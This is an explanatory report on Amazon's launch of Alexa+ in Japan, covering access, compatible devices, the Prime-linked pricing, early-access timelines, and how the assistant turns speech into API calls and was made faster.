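# Amazon's launch of Alexa+ in Japan

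## What Amazon launched in Japan, and what Alexa was before

Alexa is Amazon's voice assistant, which people usually talk to through a speaker at home. Amazon has sold it in Japan since 2017. Alexa+ is its successor, which Amazon rebuilt around large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon announced Alexa+ for Japan at a press event in Tokyo on 28 October 2026 and began giving customers access the next day.

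Alexa+ is currently free in Japan during "early access", a period in which Amazon sends out invitations on a rolling basis and continues to adjust the service. The price of 3,000 yen a month in several outlets' headlines will apply only after early access ends, and only to people who don't belong to Prime, Amazon's paid membership for delivery, video and other benefits. Amazon has given no end date, as 日本時事新聞 pointed out in *アマゾン、生成AIの「Alexa+」を国内で提供開始 プライム会員は追加料金なし、他は月3000円* (2026).

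### The event in Tokyo

Four Amazon managers spoke at the event, according to CoRRiENTE's report *アマゾンの生成AIアシスタント「Alexa+」日本上陸。10月29日から早期アクセスが開始* (2026). Mai Maruyama runs Amazon Japan's business in smart home products, Ring cameras and Echo devices (the speakers, displays and clocks that have Alexa). Koji Suzuki is in charge of Prime and marketing in Japan. Gianmaria Visconti and Michele Butti work for Alexa's international business, Visconti as regional manager and Butti as vice-president.

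Visconti argued that most AI serves one person at a time, who has to take out a phone and open an app, and that this does not suit everybody in a household. With speech alone, he said, a child could get help with homework, and an elderly relative could get help keeping track of medicine or booking a doctor's appointment. He then described five features, which *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a transcript of the speeches, records in full. People would be able to talk freely and change the subject as they liked. Alexa+ would carry out tasks as well as answer questions, learn the household's preferences, and speak in a way that suited Japan. It would eventually connect to Japanese companies such as the restaurant guide Tabelog.

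On stage, Maruyama had Alexa+ look for rainwear for a mountain hike and put the second result in her shopping cart. She then asked for a table for four at her favourite restaurant at seven in the evening on 20 November. Alexa+ found one at "Alexa Sushi", booked it and added it to her calendar. The restaurant was evidently a stand-in. Amazon's written announcement listed restaurant reservations, food delivery and ticket purchases as planned features, and 日本時事新聞 found no starting date for any of them. Customers who received invitations on 29 October therefore could not yet book a table as Maruyama had shown the day before.

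Visconti told the audience that early access would be free for all customers in Japan. Amazon (2026), in its English announcement, more carefully wrote "eligible customers", since the offer is for people who buy or already own a compatible device. Two new devices designed for Alexa+, a bedside clock called Echo Time and a new version of the small Echo Dot speaker, also went on sale on 29 October.

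### Smart speakers, wake words and APIs

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. Its microphones are always on, and it starts sending speech to Amazon's computers when it detects a wake word, usually "Alexa" (アレクサ in Japanese). Those computers do most of the interpreting and send back a spoken reply, a song, or a command for another device. In the demonstrations CoRRiENTE described, people said the wake word once at the start and then kept talking. With the older assistant, they normally had to repeat it for each new request.

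To get another machine or company to do something, a program needs an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to send requests to another. A lamp maker's API, for instance, might accept the command "on" with a code identifying the lamp, and a restaurant guide's API might accept a restaurant, a date, a time and a number of guests. Requests must follow the API's format, so a booking fails if the date is missing or in the wrong place.

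People phrase requests loosely. Someone who wants the lamp on may ask for light, complain that it is dark, or start a sentence and abandon it. Every voice assistant therefore has to turn loose speech into an exact instruction, and the original Alexa and Alexa+ differ mainly in how they do this.

### How original Alexa handled a request

Amazon launched Alexa in the United States in 2014. Speech recognition was already decades old, and Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana were helping people with simple tasks. In All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces*, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, argues that Alexa was new because outsiders could build on it. Amazon called their additions "skills", which are roughly like phone apps that people use by voice. A bank, an airline or a hobbyist can write one.

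To write a skill, a developer had to define "intents", each of which was one thing a user might want, and list the phrases a user might say to ask for it. A railway company's developer, for example, would define an intent for the next departure and write out as many ways of asking for it as came to mind, such as "when is the next train to Ueno" and "next train for Ueno", leaving a gap for the station's name. The developer then tied the intent to the code that looked up the timetable. When somebody spoke, Alexa's software turned the sound into text, matched the text to an intent, filled the gap with the station's name and ran the code.

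This works well as long as people say what the developer expected. "If I leave now, can I be in Ueno by six?" calls for the same timetable, but it barely resembles the phrases on the list and includes a time for which the developer left no gap. Alexa would probably apologize or answer a different question. Vogels acknowledges that in the early years developers had to anticipate exact phrases and keep long lists of them, while users had to remember how to call up each skill. The usual pattern was "Alexa, ask [skill name] to [command]", which he calls familiar but unnatural. He compares the arrangement to the command lines of 1970s computers, which responded only to instructions typed in the prescribed form.

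Over the years, Amazon loosened this by letting people use some skills without naming them and continue some exchanges over several turns. But the software still sorted sentences into predefined categories, which Vogels describes as the limit the team could not get past.

The old design tied a fixed phrase to a fixed action, which made it easy to learn, and the same phrase should do the same thing every time. Maruyama's examples of how Japanese households talk to Alexa were commands of this kind: "Alexa, turn on the air conditioner" and "Alexa, turn off the lights".

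A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and one that does this well enough can hold a conversation and choose actions. A developer uses an API to describe what a service can do, without listing the phrases that should trigger it, and the model determines whether a sentence about being in Ueno by six requires that service. According to Amazon, models can also make several API calls in a row, so a user can book a lunch and then tell a friend about it with one request.

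### From the first Echo in Japan to Alexa+

Alexa reached Japan three years after its American debut. On 8 November 2017 Amazon said that its speakers would go on sale there the following week. The Japan Times (2017) listed the Echo at 11,980 yen, the Echo Plus at 17,980 yen and the Echo Dot at 5,980 yen, and VentureBeat reported that Prime customers could buy the Echo for 7,980 yen in the first week. Google had brought its Home speaker to Japan a few weeks earlier, and the messaging company Line already had its own speaker, the Clova Wave. VentureBeat wrote that Amazon might struggle.

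Alexa's original launch in Japan resembled the 2026 launch of Alexa+ in some ways. At first, people had to request an invitation to buy an Echo, according to Amazon's developer site. More than 250 skills were ready at launch, and the companies then building for Alexa included All Nippon Airways, the travel agency JTB, Shiseido and The Pokémon Company. Amazon (2017) also promised an experience "designed from the ground up for Japanese customers", with a new Japanese voice and local knowledge. Amazon's similar claim in 2026 needs to be judged on how Alexa+ actually talks.

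Amazon unveiled Alexa+ on 26 February 2025, after several years of work. The work was "bumpy", according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Alexa+, its next-generation AI assistant* (2025), because Amazon wanted the new assistant to remain compatible with what it had already sold, including many older Echo devices. Amazon (2025), on a page updated in July 2026, counts more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. The company planned from the start to bring Alexa+ to every country that had Alexa. It launched first in the United States, in English, and Amazon (2025) said in its press release that teams elsewhere were already working on local versions.

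Twelve countries got Alexa+ before Japan did. The US date in the table comes from Thurrott's *Alexa+ Launches in Early Access in Canada*, and the other dates come from Amazon.

| Country | Early access began |
|---|---|
| United States | Late March 2025 |
| Canada | 20 November 2025 |
| Mexico | 22 January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 19 March 2026 |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 |
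| Germany and Austria | 7 May 2026 |
| France | 26 May 2026 |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 |
| Australia | 6 August 2026 |
| India | 16 September 2026 |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 |

Alexa+ was available only in the United States for almost eight months. Amazon then expanded it faster, adding six countries in the nine weeks between mid-April and mid-June 2026. Japan got Alexa+ about nineteen months after the United States and was the third country in the Asia-Pacific region to get it, after Australia and India.

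Only two countries had left early access by the time of the Tokyo event. TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) gives 4 February 2026 as the date for the United States, after a little over ten months. Canada followed on 11 June, after less than seven months. Mexico, which started in January, was still in early access in its tenth month. This is weak evidence for when people in Japan will have to start paying, but it suggests a wait of months rather than weeks.

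Amazon plans to add more than ten further countries in 2027, which looks like a delay. When Alexa+ reached Australia in August 2026, Thurrott's *Amazon's Alexa+ Assistant Launches in Early Access in Australia* reported that ten more markets would follow before the end of the year. By the end of October, only India and Japan had followed.

### What people in Japan use Alexa for

Figures Amazon published with the launch give a rough picture of how Japanese households used the earlier Alexa. Over the past three years, customers in Japan interacted with it nearly 30 billion times. In the last twelve months, they performed over 2.6 billion "smart home actions", such as switching on a lamp or an air conditioner. They asked over 410 million questions and checked the weather over 270 million times. Maruyama said at the event that customers played over 520 million hours of music in a year, or about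 60,000 years of continuous play.

The total covers three years and the counts for each use cover only one, so each use's share has to be estimated. If people used Alexa equally in each of the three years, the last year had about 10 billion interactions. Smart home control would then make up about 26% of them, questions about 4%, and weather checks just under 3%. Music, alarms, timers and calls presumably account for much of the remaining two-thirds or so.

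Use may well have grown, which would make the shares smaller. If there were 12 billion interactions in the last year, smart home control would account for 22% of them and questions for a little over 3%. Whatever the yearly total, Amazon counted more than six smart home actions for every question. That is about seven million actions and just over one million questions per day.

All of these numbers are Amazon's own, and Amazon has not defined its categories. It is unclear whether a weather check also counts as a question, or whether an "action" is the same as a request. CoRRiENTE saw a demonstration in which the words "tidy up" started a robot vacuum cleaner, turned off the lights and put on music for a pet. If Amazon counts that as one interaction but two or three actions, the share of spoken requests that concern the home is below a quarter. Visconti also mentioned more than 15 million connected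 smart home devices in Japan. At 2.6 billion actions a year, each device would average about one action every two days, which is plausible for lamps and air conditioners but does not suggest constant use.

Even if the figures are well off, people in Japan seem to have used Alexa far more to turn things on and off than to ask questions. They may prefer to use a speaker that way, or the old design may equally have taught them to, since it handled short fixed commands best and people tend to stop asking questions after a few are misunderstood. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because nearly all of them date from before anyone in Japan outside Amazon's trials could talk to Alexa+.

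## How customers get access, on which devices, and what it costs

Customers in Japan can join early access by buying a new device that supports Alexa+, or by getting an invitation for a device they already own. Qualifying purchases are Echo devices, Fire TV players (which plug into a television for streaming video) and some Panasonic and JVC televisions with Fire TV built in, according to 日本時事新聞. For the other countries still in early access, Amazon mentions only new Echo devices.

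People who already own a compatible device don't have to buy anything. Amazon sends them invitations in batches, and they can also request one on the "newalexa" page of Amazon.co.jp. Amazon didn't say in its announcement how large the batches are or how long the wait usually is, and it hasn't promised that a request will bring an invitation sooner. In the United States and the United Kingdom, Echo owners can also sign up by telling the speaker "Alexa, upgrade!", according to the American and British versions of Amazon's help page *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*. Amazon didn't mention this option in its announcement for Japan.

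### Who is eligible

Early access is free, whether or not a customer belongs to Prime. Visconti promised it to "all" customers, but Amazon's written version limits it to those who are "eligible". The first requirement is a compatible device.

Customers' accounts probably have to meet certain conditions as well. In the United Kingdom, where Alexa+ is also in early access, Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* restricts the service to personal accounts with a supported location, on devices with a supported language. If Amazon applies the same rules in Japan, company accounts would not qualify, and foreign residents with American or British accounts might need to change their country setting first.

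Alexa+ runs on phones and computers, but the device requirement appears to exclude people who have only those devices for now.

### Which older devices work

Amazon did not name the models that can't run Alexa+ in its announcement for Japan. It has done so elsewhere, on a help page titled *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices*. In the United States, Alexa+ does not work on:

- the first and second generations of the Echo
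- the first Echo Dot
- the first and second generations of the Echo Show, a speaker with a screen
- the first Echo Spot, a small round device with a screen
- the Amazon Tap, a portable speaker
- Fire TVs with version 5 of Amazon's Fire OS software
- tablets with versions 5, 6 or 7 of Fire OS, and the Fire 7 tablet

The British list is the same except that it leaves out the first Echo Dot and the Tap. Japan's will probably be similar, since the limits seem to depend on the age of the hardware and software.

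That would matter to some of Amazon's earliest Echo customers in Japan. The first Echo and Echo Dot sold there, in 2017, were both second-generation models. Both lists include that Echo but not that Dot. Dot buyers may therefore get Alexa+ on their speaker, but Echo buyers, who paid twice as much, need a new one.

A device that isn't on the list may still not get Alexa+ on the first day. Thurrott reported that Alexa+ ran on only some Echo devices when early access began in Canada. In the United Kingdom, Amazon warns that new features will reach compatible devices gradually.

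Unsupported devices continue to run the original Alexa after their owner gets Alexa+, so a household can have both assistants at once. In the living room, Alexa+ could turn down the air conditioner when someone remarks that it's getting hot, but an old Echo in the kitchen would still need the fixed command.

### The phone app and the browser version

Customers with access can also use Alexa+ in the Alexa app on a phone and in a web browser at alexa.jp, according to *Amazon、生成AI搭載の「Alexa+」を日本で提供開始* (コグレマサト, 2026). The browser version looks much like other chatbots. A photograph in Amazon's announcement shows a Japanese page that greets the user by name, with a text box and suggested requests.

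The app's main advantage over a speaker is that it accepts documents. A user can upload a school timetable or an appliance manual and ask questions about it. CoRRiENTE described a demonstration at the Tokyo event in which somebody photographed a school handout and a vaccination notice. Alexa+ picked out the dates and costs and entered the appointments in a calendar. One appointment clashed with a child's lesson, so Alexa+ drafted an email to report the absence and sent it from the user's account after recognizing their voice.

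Conversations carry over between devices. Amazon's example is a user who looks up a recipe on an Echo Show in the kitchen and goes back to it on a phone while out. In a video at the event, a member of Amazon's Japanese test group said she uploaded a picture of a school trip schedule from her phone and could then have other devices in the house read it out.

### Going back to original Alexa

Customers in Japan do not seem to have to switch to Alexa+. At the Canadian launch, Amazon said the original Alexa would remain free for people who did not want to upgrade, and there is little reason to expect Japan to differ while Amazon still has to run the original for its older speakers.

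Amazon did not explain in its Japanese launch announcement whether customers who switch to Alexa+ can switch back. Customers in the United States can, according to Amazon's American help page, and those in Japan probably can too. But people who depend on particular commands, such as an elderly relative who has used the same ones for years, may want to check before accepting an invitation. Amazon also refers in its help pages to an *account* with Alexa+, which suggests that accepting switches every compatible speaker in the home at once. If so, a family can't try the new assistant in one room first.

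### The new Echo Dot and Echo Time

Amazon (2026) unveiled five new devices on the day of the Tokyo event. Two of them went on sale in Japan with Alexa+, a new Echo Dot at 17,980 yen and the Echo Time at 35,980 yen. Customers who already have a compatible device don't need either one to use Alexa+.

The Echo Dot contains Amazon's AZ3 chip, part of which is specialized for running AI on the device. Amazon uses it to filter out background noise and detect conversation more accurately. Both matter more with Alexa+ because people no longer repeat the wake word each time, so the speaker has to distinguish speech meant for it from speech meant for someone else in the room or coming from the television.

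This is also the first Echo Dot with a smart home hub, which connects lamps, locks and other devices directly to the speaker, some of which would otherwise need a separate box. The speaker can extend a Wi-Fi network by up to 92 square metres, but according to CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、スマートクロック「Echo Time」と新型「Echo Dot」発売* (2026), this works only with equipment from eero, a company Amazon owns. Sensors measure the room's temperature and detect whether anybody is there. Amazon claims the speaker has 50% more bass than the previous model.

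As a result, the new Echo Dot costs three times as much as the model Amazon sold in 2017, when it was the cheap way to get Alexa.

The Echo Time is a half-sphere with a round 3.2-inch touchscreen and more than 100 combinations of clock designs. Amazon left out a camera for privacy in the bedroom, so the clock can't make video calls. It has the same temperature and presence sensors as the Echo Dot, and it uses ultrasound to track a sleeper's breathing without a wristband. A "smart alarm" uses the breathing data to choose a suitable moment to wake the person, gradually brightening the screen and raising the volume as the set time approaches.

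The smart alarm and sleep monitor, the features that most distinguish the 35,980 yen clock from cheaper ones, require Alexa+. When early access ends, owners who aren't Prime members will have to pay for a subscription to keep using them. Amazon discloses this in a note to its announcement, according to 日本時事新聞, but buyers who see only the word "free" could easily miss it.

### Why the separate price steers people to Prime

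Amazon will include Alexa+ in Prime, which costs 600 yen a month or 5,900 yen a year. Alexa+ alone will cost 3,000 yen a month.

| After early access | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ alone | 3,000 yen | 36,000 yen |
| Prime with Alexa+, monthly payment | 600 yen | 7,200 yen |
| Prime with Alexa+, annual payment | not available | 5,900 yen |

Alexa+ alone costs 3,000 yen a month, five times as much as Prime, which includes it. Two months of Alexa+ cost more than an annual Prime membership. Someone who wants only Alexa+, and only for a month, would save 2,400 yen by joining Prime and then cancelling.

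The difference in cost is also more than the price of the speaker. A household that buys the new Echo Dot and pays for Prime would spend 23,880 yen over the first year of paid service. If it subscribed to Alexa+ without Prime, it would spend 53,980 yen.

Almost nobody who compares the two prices should choose the 3,000 yen subscription. It mainly affects people without Prime who have grown used to Alexa+ during the free period. When that period ends, they can pay 3,000 yen a month for Alexa+ alone, pay 600 yen a month for Prime with Alexa+ included, or do without. Marketers call an option like the 3,000 yen subscription a decoy, because the seller expects few people to take it but it makes the alternative look generous. The price also lets Amazon present Alexa+ to existing Prime members as a benefit worth 3,000 yen a month, even if hardly anyone pays that.

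The same criticism came up in the United States, where Alexa+ alone costs about 20 dollars a month. *Amazon: Alexa+ now available for everyone in the USA* (heise online) called the standalone subscription "a very bad deal" because Prime costs less there too and includes more.

Amazon has priced Alexa+ like the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, which also costs 3,000 yen a month according to the headline of an article by 石井徹 (2026) in Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine. That is presumably the price of the Plus plan, since OpenAI sells several plans. Prime members, though, pay nothing extra for Alexa+. The two products overlap only in part. ChatGPT subscribers mostly pay for a more capable model and higher limits for work they do on a screen, while much of what Alexa+ offers is control of a home.

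### Prices in other countries

In every country with Alexa+, Amazon charges people without Prime a monthly price and Prime members nothing extra. The American price in the table comes from 日本時事新聞, and the others come from Amazon.

| Country | Monthly price without Prime | Paid service has begun |
|---|---|---|
| United States | US$19.99 | Yes |
| Canada | C$27.99 plus tax | Yes |
| Mexico | 399 pesos | No |
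| United Kingdom | £19.99 | No |
| Italy, Spain, Germany, Austria, France | €22.99 | No |
| Brazil | R$99.90 | No |
| Australia | A$29.99 | No |
| India | 2,000 rupees | No |
| Japan | 3,000 yen | No |

Subscribers in Brazil will also get two terabytes of photo storage. In India, only members with the full Prime plan will get Alexa+ at no extra cost, while members on the cheaper Prime Lite and Prime Shopping Edition plans will have to pay for it like customers without Prime. Amazon has announced no such exception for Japan, but it hasn't specifically said whether Prime Student, which costs 300 yen a month, includes Alexa+.

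Japan's price for Alexa+ is fairly low by one measure. Amazon charges 3,000 yen for the subscription, which costs 19.99 dollars in the United States, or about 150 yen per dollar of the American price. For the new Echo Dot, which costs 99.99 dollars in the United States, it charges about 180 yen per dollar. Relative to American prices, the subscription is about a sixth cheaper than the speaker. Only the Japanese prices include tax, but that applies to both products, so it doesn't explain the gap. Amazon may have wanted a round number or to match ChatGPT's price.

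### What Amazon gains from the bundle

At the Tokyo event, Suzuki, the head of Prime in Japan, explained the bundle by saying that Alexa+ would enrich members' lives, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*. He presented Alexa+ as part of Amazon's long use of technology to improve shopping, after product recommendations and warehouse robots.

Amazon opened a website for Alexa+ to the American public in January 2026. An Ars Technica article at the time, excerpted in Briefly's *Amazon Alexa+ released to the general public via an early access website*, argued that the prices suggest Amazon wants the assistant to push people towards Prime. Alexa+ can then earn money through Amazon's shops and grocery deliveries.

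These explanations could both be true, and the prices fit the critics' reading well. The bundle makes more sense if Amazon expects few people to pay 36,000 yen a year for the assistant and values Prime members for other reasons. If it expected many people to pay that much, it would be giving up a lot of money by including the assistant in a 5,900 yen membership. Members have already paid for delivery, so they have a reason to order from Amazon instead of a competitor. An assistant that puts rainwear in the shopping cart on request makes ordering even easier. A family that uses Alexa+ every day to run its lights and calendar also has another reason to keep Prime.

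Amazon's costs are harder to judge. By the autumn of 2025, it had spent billions of dollars and several years updating Alexa with AI, according to Reuters' *Discover Amazon's latest AI-enhanced devices featuring Alexa+* (2025). Each reply also adds to the cost, because a large language model needs computing power to produce it. Amazon says customers talk to the new Alexa two to three times as much as before, but Prime members pay the same fee however much they use it, so the extra use raises Amazon's computing costs without raising its income from their fees.

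Amazon does not publish separate revenue or profit figures for its devices or for Alexa, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra shopping and memberships cover this. The critics' explanation of what the prices are for is plausible, but they have no evidence yet that the plan works, especially in Japan, where nobody has had to choose between the two subscriptions.

### How early access ends

Since Amazon has set no end date for Japan, the American and Canadian launches are the best guide to what will happen there.

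Amazon reported that tens of millions of people in the United States joined early access before it closed. The website that opened in January 2026 also let people try Alexa+ for free without an Amazon device. In February, Amazon opened the service to everyone. Chain Store Age's *Amazon offers next-gen Alexa model as Prime perk, puts in wide release* described three tiers: Prime members had full use at no extra cost, other people could pay $19.99 a month for it, and anyone could use a limited version for free.

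The free version works only in the app, in a browser and on some devices that connect through the app, not on Echo speakers, Fire TVs or Fire tablets. Americans without Prime therefore have to pay to use Alexa+ on an Echo speaker, or use the original Alexa there.

Early access in Canada lasted 29 weeks. Alexa+ then became available nationwide in English and French, and customers without Prime could get it at the price in the table.

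Japan's early access would end on 20 May 2027 if it lasted as long as Canada's, or around early September if it lasted as long as the American one. Amazon has not committed to either date. It may well wait until the restaurant, food delivery and ticket services it has promised are working, since starting to charge for an assistant that still lacked them would be awkward.

Japanese users without Prime also don't know exactly what will happen on the last day of early access. In the United Kingdom, Amazon's help page promises not to charge people automatically when early access ends. In India, too, access for people outside the full Prime plan will not renew automatically. Amazon will probably do the same in Japan, and people who do nothing will most likely go back to the original Alexa on their speakers. Amazon has not announced a free version for Japan like the American one, although its existing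 website, alexa.jp, could offer one.

日本時事新聞 objected that people without Prime can't compare what they get now with what they would be paying for later, because Amazon hasn't said when the missing services will arrive or when billing will start. The newspaper wants Amazon to announce both dates before it starts charging. The billing date matters much less to Prime members, because their price won't change when early access ends.

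## How a spoken request becomes an answer or an action

The most detailed public account of how Alexa+ works comes from a talk in December 2025 at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, described what the new assistant had to do. Luu Tran, one of the engineers who built it, described his team's difficulty in making it accurate and fast enough. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* is a machine-made transcript of the talk, and is more reliable for the ideas than for the exact words. For example, Kazuya's earlier version mistakenly has Rupanagudi's camera pointing at a "football field" instead of his dog's food bowl.

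Tran and Rupanagudi were describing the American service, almost eleven months before Alexa+ reached Japan. The Japanese version very likely follows the same steps, because Amazon has been adapting one system country by country.

### Following one request

Somebody comes by to feed Rupanagudi's golden retriever, Daisy, while he is at work. He pointed a camera from Ring, Amazon's home security brand, at her bowl and asked Alexa+ to let him know if she is not fed by noon. He gets a notification on any day when nobody has fed her by then.

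As soon as an Echo detects the wake word, and before the user has finished asking, Amazon's system prefetches facts it will probably need, such as which device the user is talking to, that device's time zone, and the user's account. The system needs the time zone to interpret a word like "noon". Speech recognition software turns the user's speech into text. The system also needs information about the household, for example that Daisy is a cream-coloured golden retriever and that one of the Ring cameras can see her bowl.

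A large language model then picks an "expert", Amazon's name for a bundle of APIs, instructions and tools for one kind of task, such as music or reminders. This step is called routing. Tran said that a notification, reminder or calendar expert might each look suitable for the Daisy request. He thought routing was probably the hardest and most important step, because the system can hardly recover from a mistake there. Every later step depends on what the chosen expert offers. A calendar expert might enter "feed Daisy" at noon every day, which sounds close to the request, but Rupanagudi wouldn't learn from it whether Daisy had eaten.

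Once the model has chosen the reminder expert, it picks one of that expert's APIs, here the one that creates a reminder. It then fills in the API's parameters, which are like the blanks on a form. Tran listed five for a reminder. Amazon hasn't published the real format, so the right-hand column below is a guess at what Daisy's reminder would contain.

| What the API needs | Likely value for Daisy |
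|---|---|
| When to send the notification | Noon, in the household's time zone |
| On what condition | The camera has not seen a cream golden retriever eating that day |
| How often | Every day |
| To whom | Rupanagudi |
| With what message | "Daisy hasn't been fed yet" |

Only some of these values come from the spoken sentence. Rupanagudi didn't say who should get the notification or how to word it. "By noon" doesn't specify when the day starts, and a system that started counting too early might accept last night's dinner as breakfast. He asked whether anybody had *fed* Daisy, but he described the task to his audience as detecting a dog eating, which a camera can do more easily.

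Once the blanks are filled in, ordinary software runs the API call and Alexa+ confirms the reminder aloud. Rupanagudi wanted the confirmation within a couple of seconds at most. Every morning after that, the system has to look for a dog eating and record whether it found one. He did not explain which software examines the video or how often it makes mistakes. If the software mistook Daisy sniffing an empty bowl for a meal, the user would get no warning that she hadn't eaten.

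When a company has no API for what a customer wants, Alexa+ can use the company's website as a person would, Amazon said in 2025. This lets the assistant deal with many more businesses, but it is less dependable than using an API because a website has no fixed format for requests and its owner can rearrange the pages at any time.

### Why small errors add up

Before it can create the reminder, the system has to get four things right: the expert, the API, the parameters to fill in, and their values. Suppose it makes each decision correctly 98% of the time. (The figure is an illustration, since Amazon doesn't publish its own.) The chance that all four are right is then

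0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

or 92%. A family that made twenty requests a day would run into a failure or two daily, even though every single step looks reliable. Counting each of the five values in Daisy's reminder as a separate decision makes eight decisions in all, and the result drops to about 85%. To get four decisions right 98% of the time, the system would need 99.5% accuracy at each.

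The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that nothing corrects them. Alexa+ can do better if it asks about unclear requests. Still, the arithmetic explains why Tran's team worked on the accuracy of every step, and why he thought the stakes were higher than for a chatbot. A user can ignore a chatbot's poor answer but has to cancel a wrong booking.

The original Alexa also went through a chain of steps and made mistakes, but when it couldn't match a sentence to anything on its lists, it often just apologized. A language model will nearly always produce something plausible. Rupanagudi gave the example of telling a model that a room looks dark. The model might infer that it should switch on a lamp, then try to switch on one that doesn't exist in that home.

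### How longer prompts made Alexa+ less accurate

For each request, the model receives a prompt, which is a text containing instructions, a description of the available experts, facts about the household, and what the customer just said. Tran's team began by adding examples to the prompt, each pairing something a customer might say with the correct API call. This helped at first, but the engineers kept adding examples to fix bugs, and after a while accuracy went down.

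Tran gave several reasons. The model followed particular examples too closely, even when a request differed from them. It lost track of instructions when the prompt contained too much. Some examples contradicted each other because engineers had added them at different times to fix different bugs. The team eventually removed many of the examples.

Facts about the home caused a similar problem. To carry out "turn on the lights", the model needs a list of the household's lamps. Tran found that including this list with music requests, where it is irrelevant, made the responses less accurate. He compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because a fix for lighting would cause trouble somewhere else. The engineers had to choose which facts to supply for each kind of request, which developers now call context engineering.

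Even correct instructions could do harm if they were too obvious. Telling the model to use an API named "create reminder" for creating reminders is unnecessary and takes attention away from the other instructions. Redesigning an API so that its purpose was clear without any examples worked better.

With their examples, the engineers had started to collect phrases again, as developers did for the original Alexa, this time inside the prompt.

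Tran gave no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell how large these effects were. He also said that the models his team started with were much weaker than those available by the end of 2025, and newer ones may handle a crowded prompt better. But a shorter prompt is also faster and cheaper to process, which would be reason enough to leave information about lamps out of the prompt for a music request.

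### How Amazon made Alexa+ faster

Once the new assistant was accurate enough, it was too slow. People who ask it to turn on a light expect that to happen almost at once, whereas people using a chatbot on a screen can start reading while the rest of the answer appears.

The engineers first tried techniques that were common long before language models. One was prefetching, which they used to look up the time zone in Daisy's case. Another was making API calls in parallel when they don't depend on each other's results. In a hypothetical example, if checking a calendar takes 0.4 seconds and checking the weather takes 0.5, doing both at once takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.9.

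Amazon also used streaming, which means starting on a request before the customer has finished speaking. In English, the system can start preparing the reminder expert as soon as it hears "let me know when". A Japanese speaker would normally put "let me know" at the end of the sentence, so streaming presumably saves less time in Japan.

These methods helped, but most of the remaining delay came from the language model. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can read a prompt's tokens largely in parallel, but it has to write its output one token at a time. Tran said that, with the models his team used, an output token took several orders of magnitude (at least a hundred times) longer than an input token.

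#### No written-out reasoning

Many models give better answers if they first write out their reasoning, a technique called chain of thought. For Daisy, a model might write that the customer seems to want a reminder and that it should therefore look at the reminder expert's APIs. The model has to generate this text before it answers or acts, which takes time. At, say, 100 tokens a second, sixty tokens of reasoning would add 0.6 seconds.

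During development, Amazon's engineers turned on written-out reasoning to see why a model had gone wrong. Tran advised against leaving it on in a live service, although he acknowledged that reasoning can make a model more accurate.

#### Prompt caching and shorter identifiers

Most of a prompt, such as the description of Alexa's role and the list of experts, is the same from one request to the next. With prompt caching, the system saves the model's work on that part and reuses it. AI companies now offer this as a standard feature, but it did not exist when Amazon started work on Alexa+, so Tran's team developed it with AWS and the companies that supplied the models.

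The saved work is valid only up to the first token that differs, so material that stays the same has to go first. For example, if only the last 500 tokens of a 5,000-token prompt are about the customer and the request, the system can reuse its work on the first 4,500 and process only the rest. If the customer's name came at the top instead, the system would have to process all 5,000 again.

The order of a prompt also affects how the model behaves. Tran found that models give somewhat more weight to instructions near the end. A permanent rule belongs at the beginning for speed, but the model may follow it more closely at the end, so the engineers had to find an order that worked for both speed and compliance.

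Identifiers were another source of wasted tokens. A lamp or a speaker needs a long code that no other device in the world shares, but the model only has to tell it apart from the other devices in the prompt. Amazon's software replaces the long code with a short one before the prompt reaches the model, then restores the original in the model's output so that the device's maker receives the right code. Tran called this minification. It also makes caching more effective, because with short, generic codes, the prompt for a request such as "Alexa, stop" can be identical for many households.

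The engineers shortened their instructions too, sometimes by asking a language model how to make them clearer. Tran called this "instruction tuning", although AI researchers normally use that term for a way of training models.

#### Fewer, larger APIs

According to Tran, using the language model fewer times per request increased speed the most. His team did this largely by merging small APIs into bigger ones.

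Suppose setting up Daisy's reminder took four APIs: one to find the camera, one to define what it should look for, one to set the schedule and one to choose who gets the notification. If the model needed half a second to prepare each call, and each call depended on the one before, the customer would wait two seconds for the model alone. With a single API that took all of this information, the model would run only once. That run might take longer than half a second because the model would have more details to fill in, but it would probably take much less than two seconds. Ordinary code, which is faster and more predictable than a language model, would do the rest.

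Amazon also trained some of the general models it got from suppliers on the kinds of requests Alexa customers make. Tran said the resulting models suited the work better and ran faster.

How fast Alexa+ seems to a customer depends partly on what it says. When Mai Maruyama asked for a restaurant table at the Tokyo event, Alexa+ first told her that it would check for availability, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*. Saying this makes the pause feel shorter and gives the system a second or two to do the work.

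### Starting before the answer is certain

A small language model is usually faster than a large one but makes more mistakes. Amazon found a way, called speculative execution, to use both for the same request. The system sends the request to both models at the same time and starts acting on the small model's choice of expert and API as soon as it arrives. If the large model then makes the same choice, the work is already under way. Otherwise, the system discards that work and follows the large model.

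Amazon hasn't published timings, so here is an example with invented numbers. The fast model takes 0.3 seconds and is right 85% of the time. The slow model takes 1.0 second and, for simplicity, is always right. In 85 of every 100 requests the right action starts after 0.3 seconds, and in the other 15 it starts after 1.0 second. The average is

0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.405 seconds

compared with a full second if the system had waited for the slow model every time.

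Most requests would feel quick, but about one in seven would take as long as before. The average assumes that dropping the wrong action takes no time. If undoing it took a second, the average would rise to about 0.56 seconds, still much faster than waiting. The advantage would disappear only if undoing took about four seconds.

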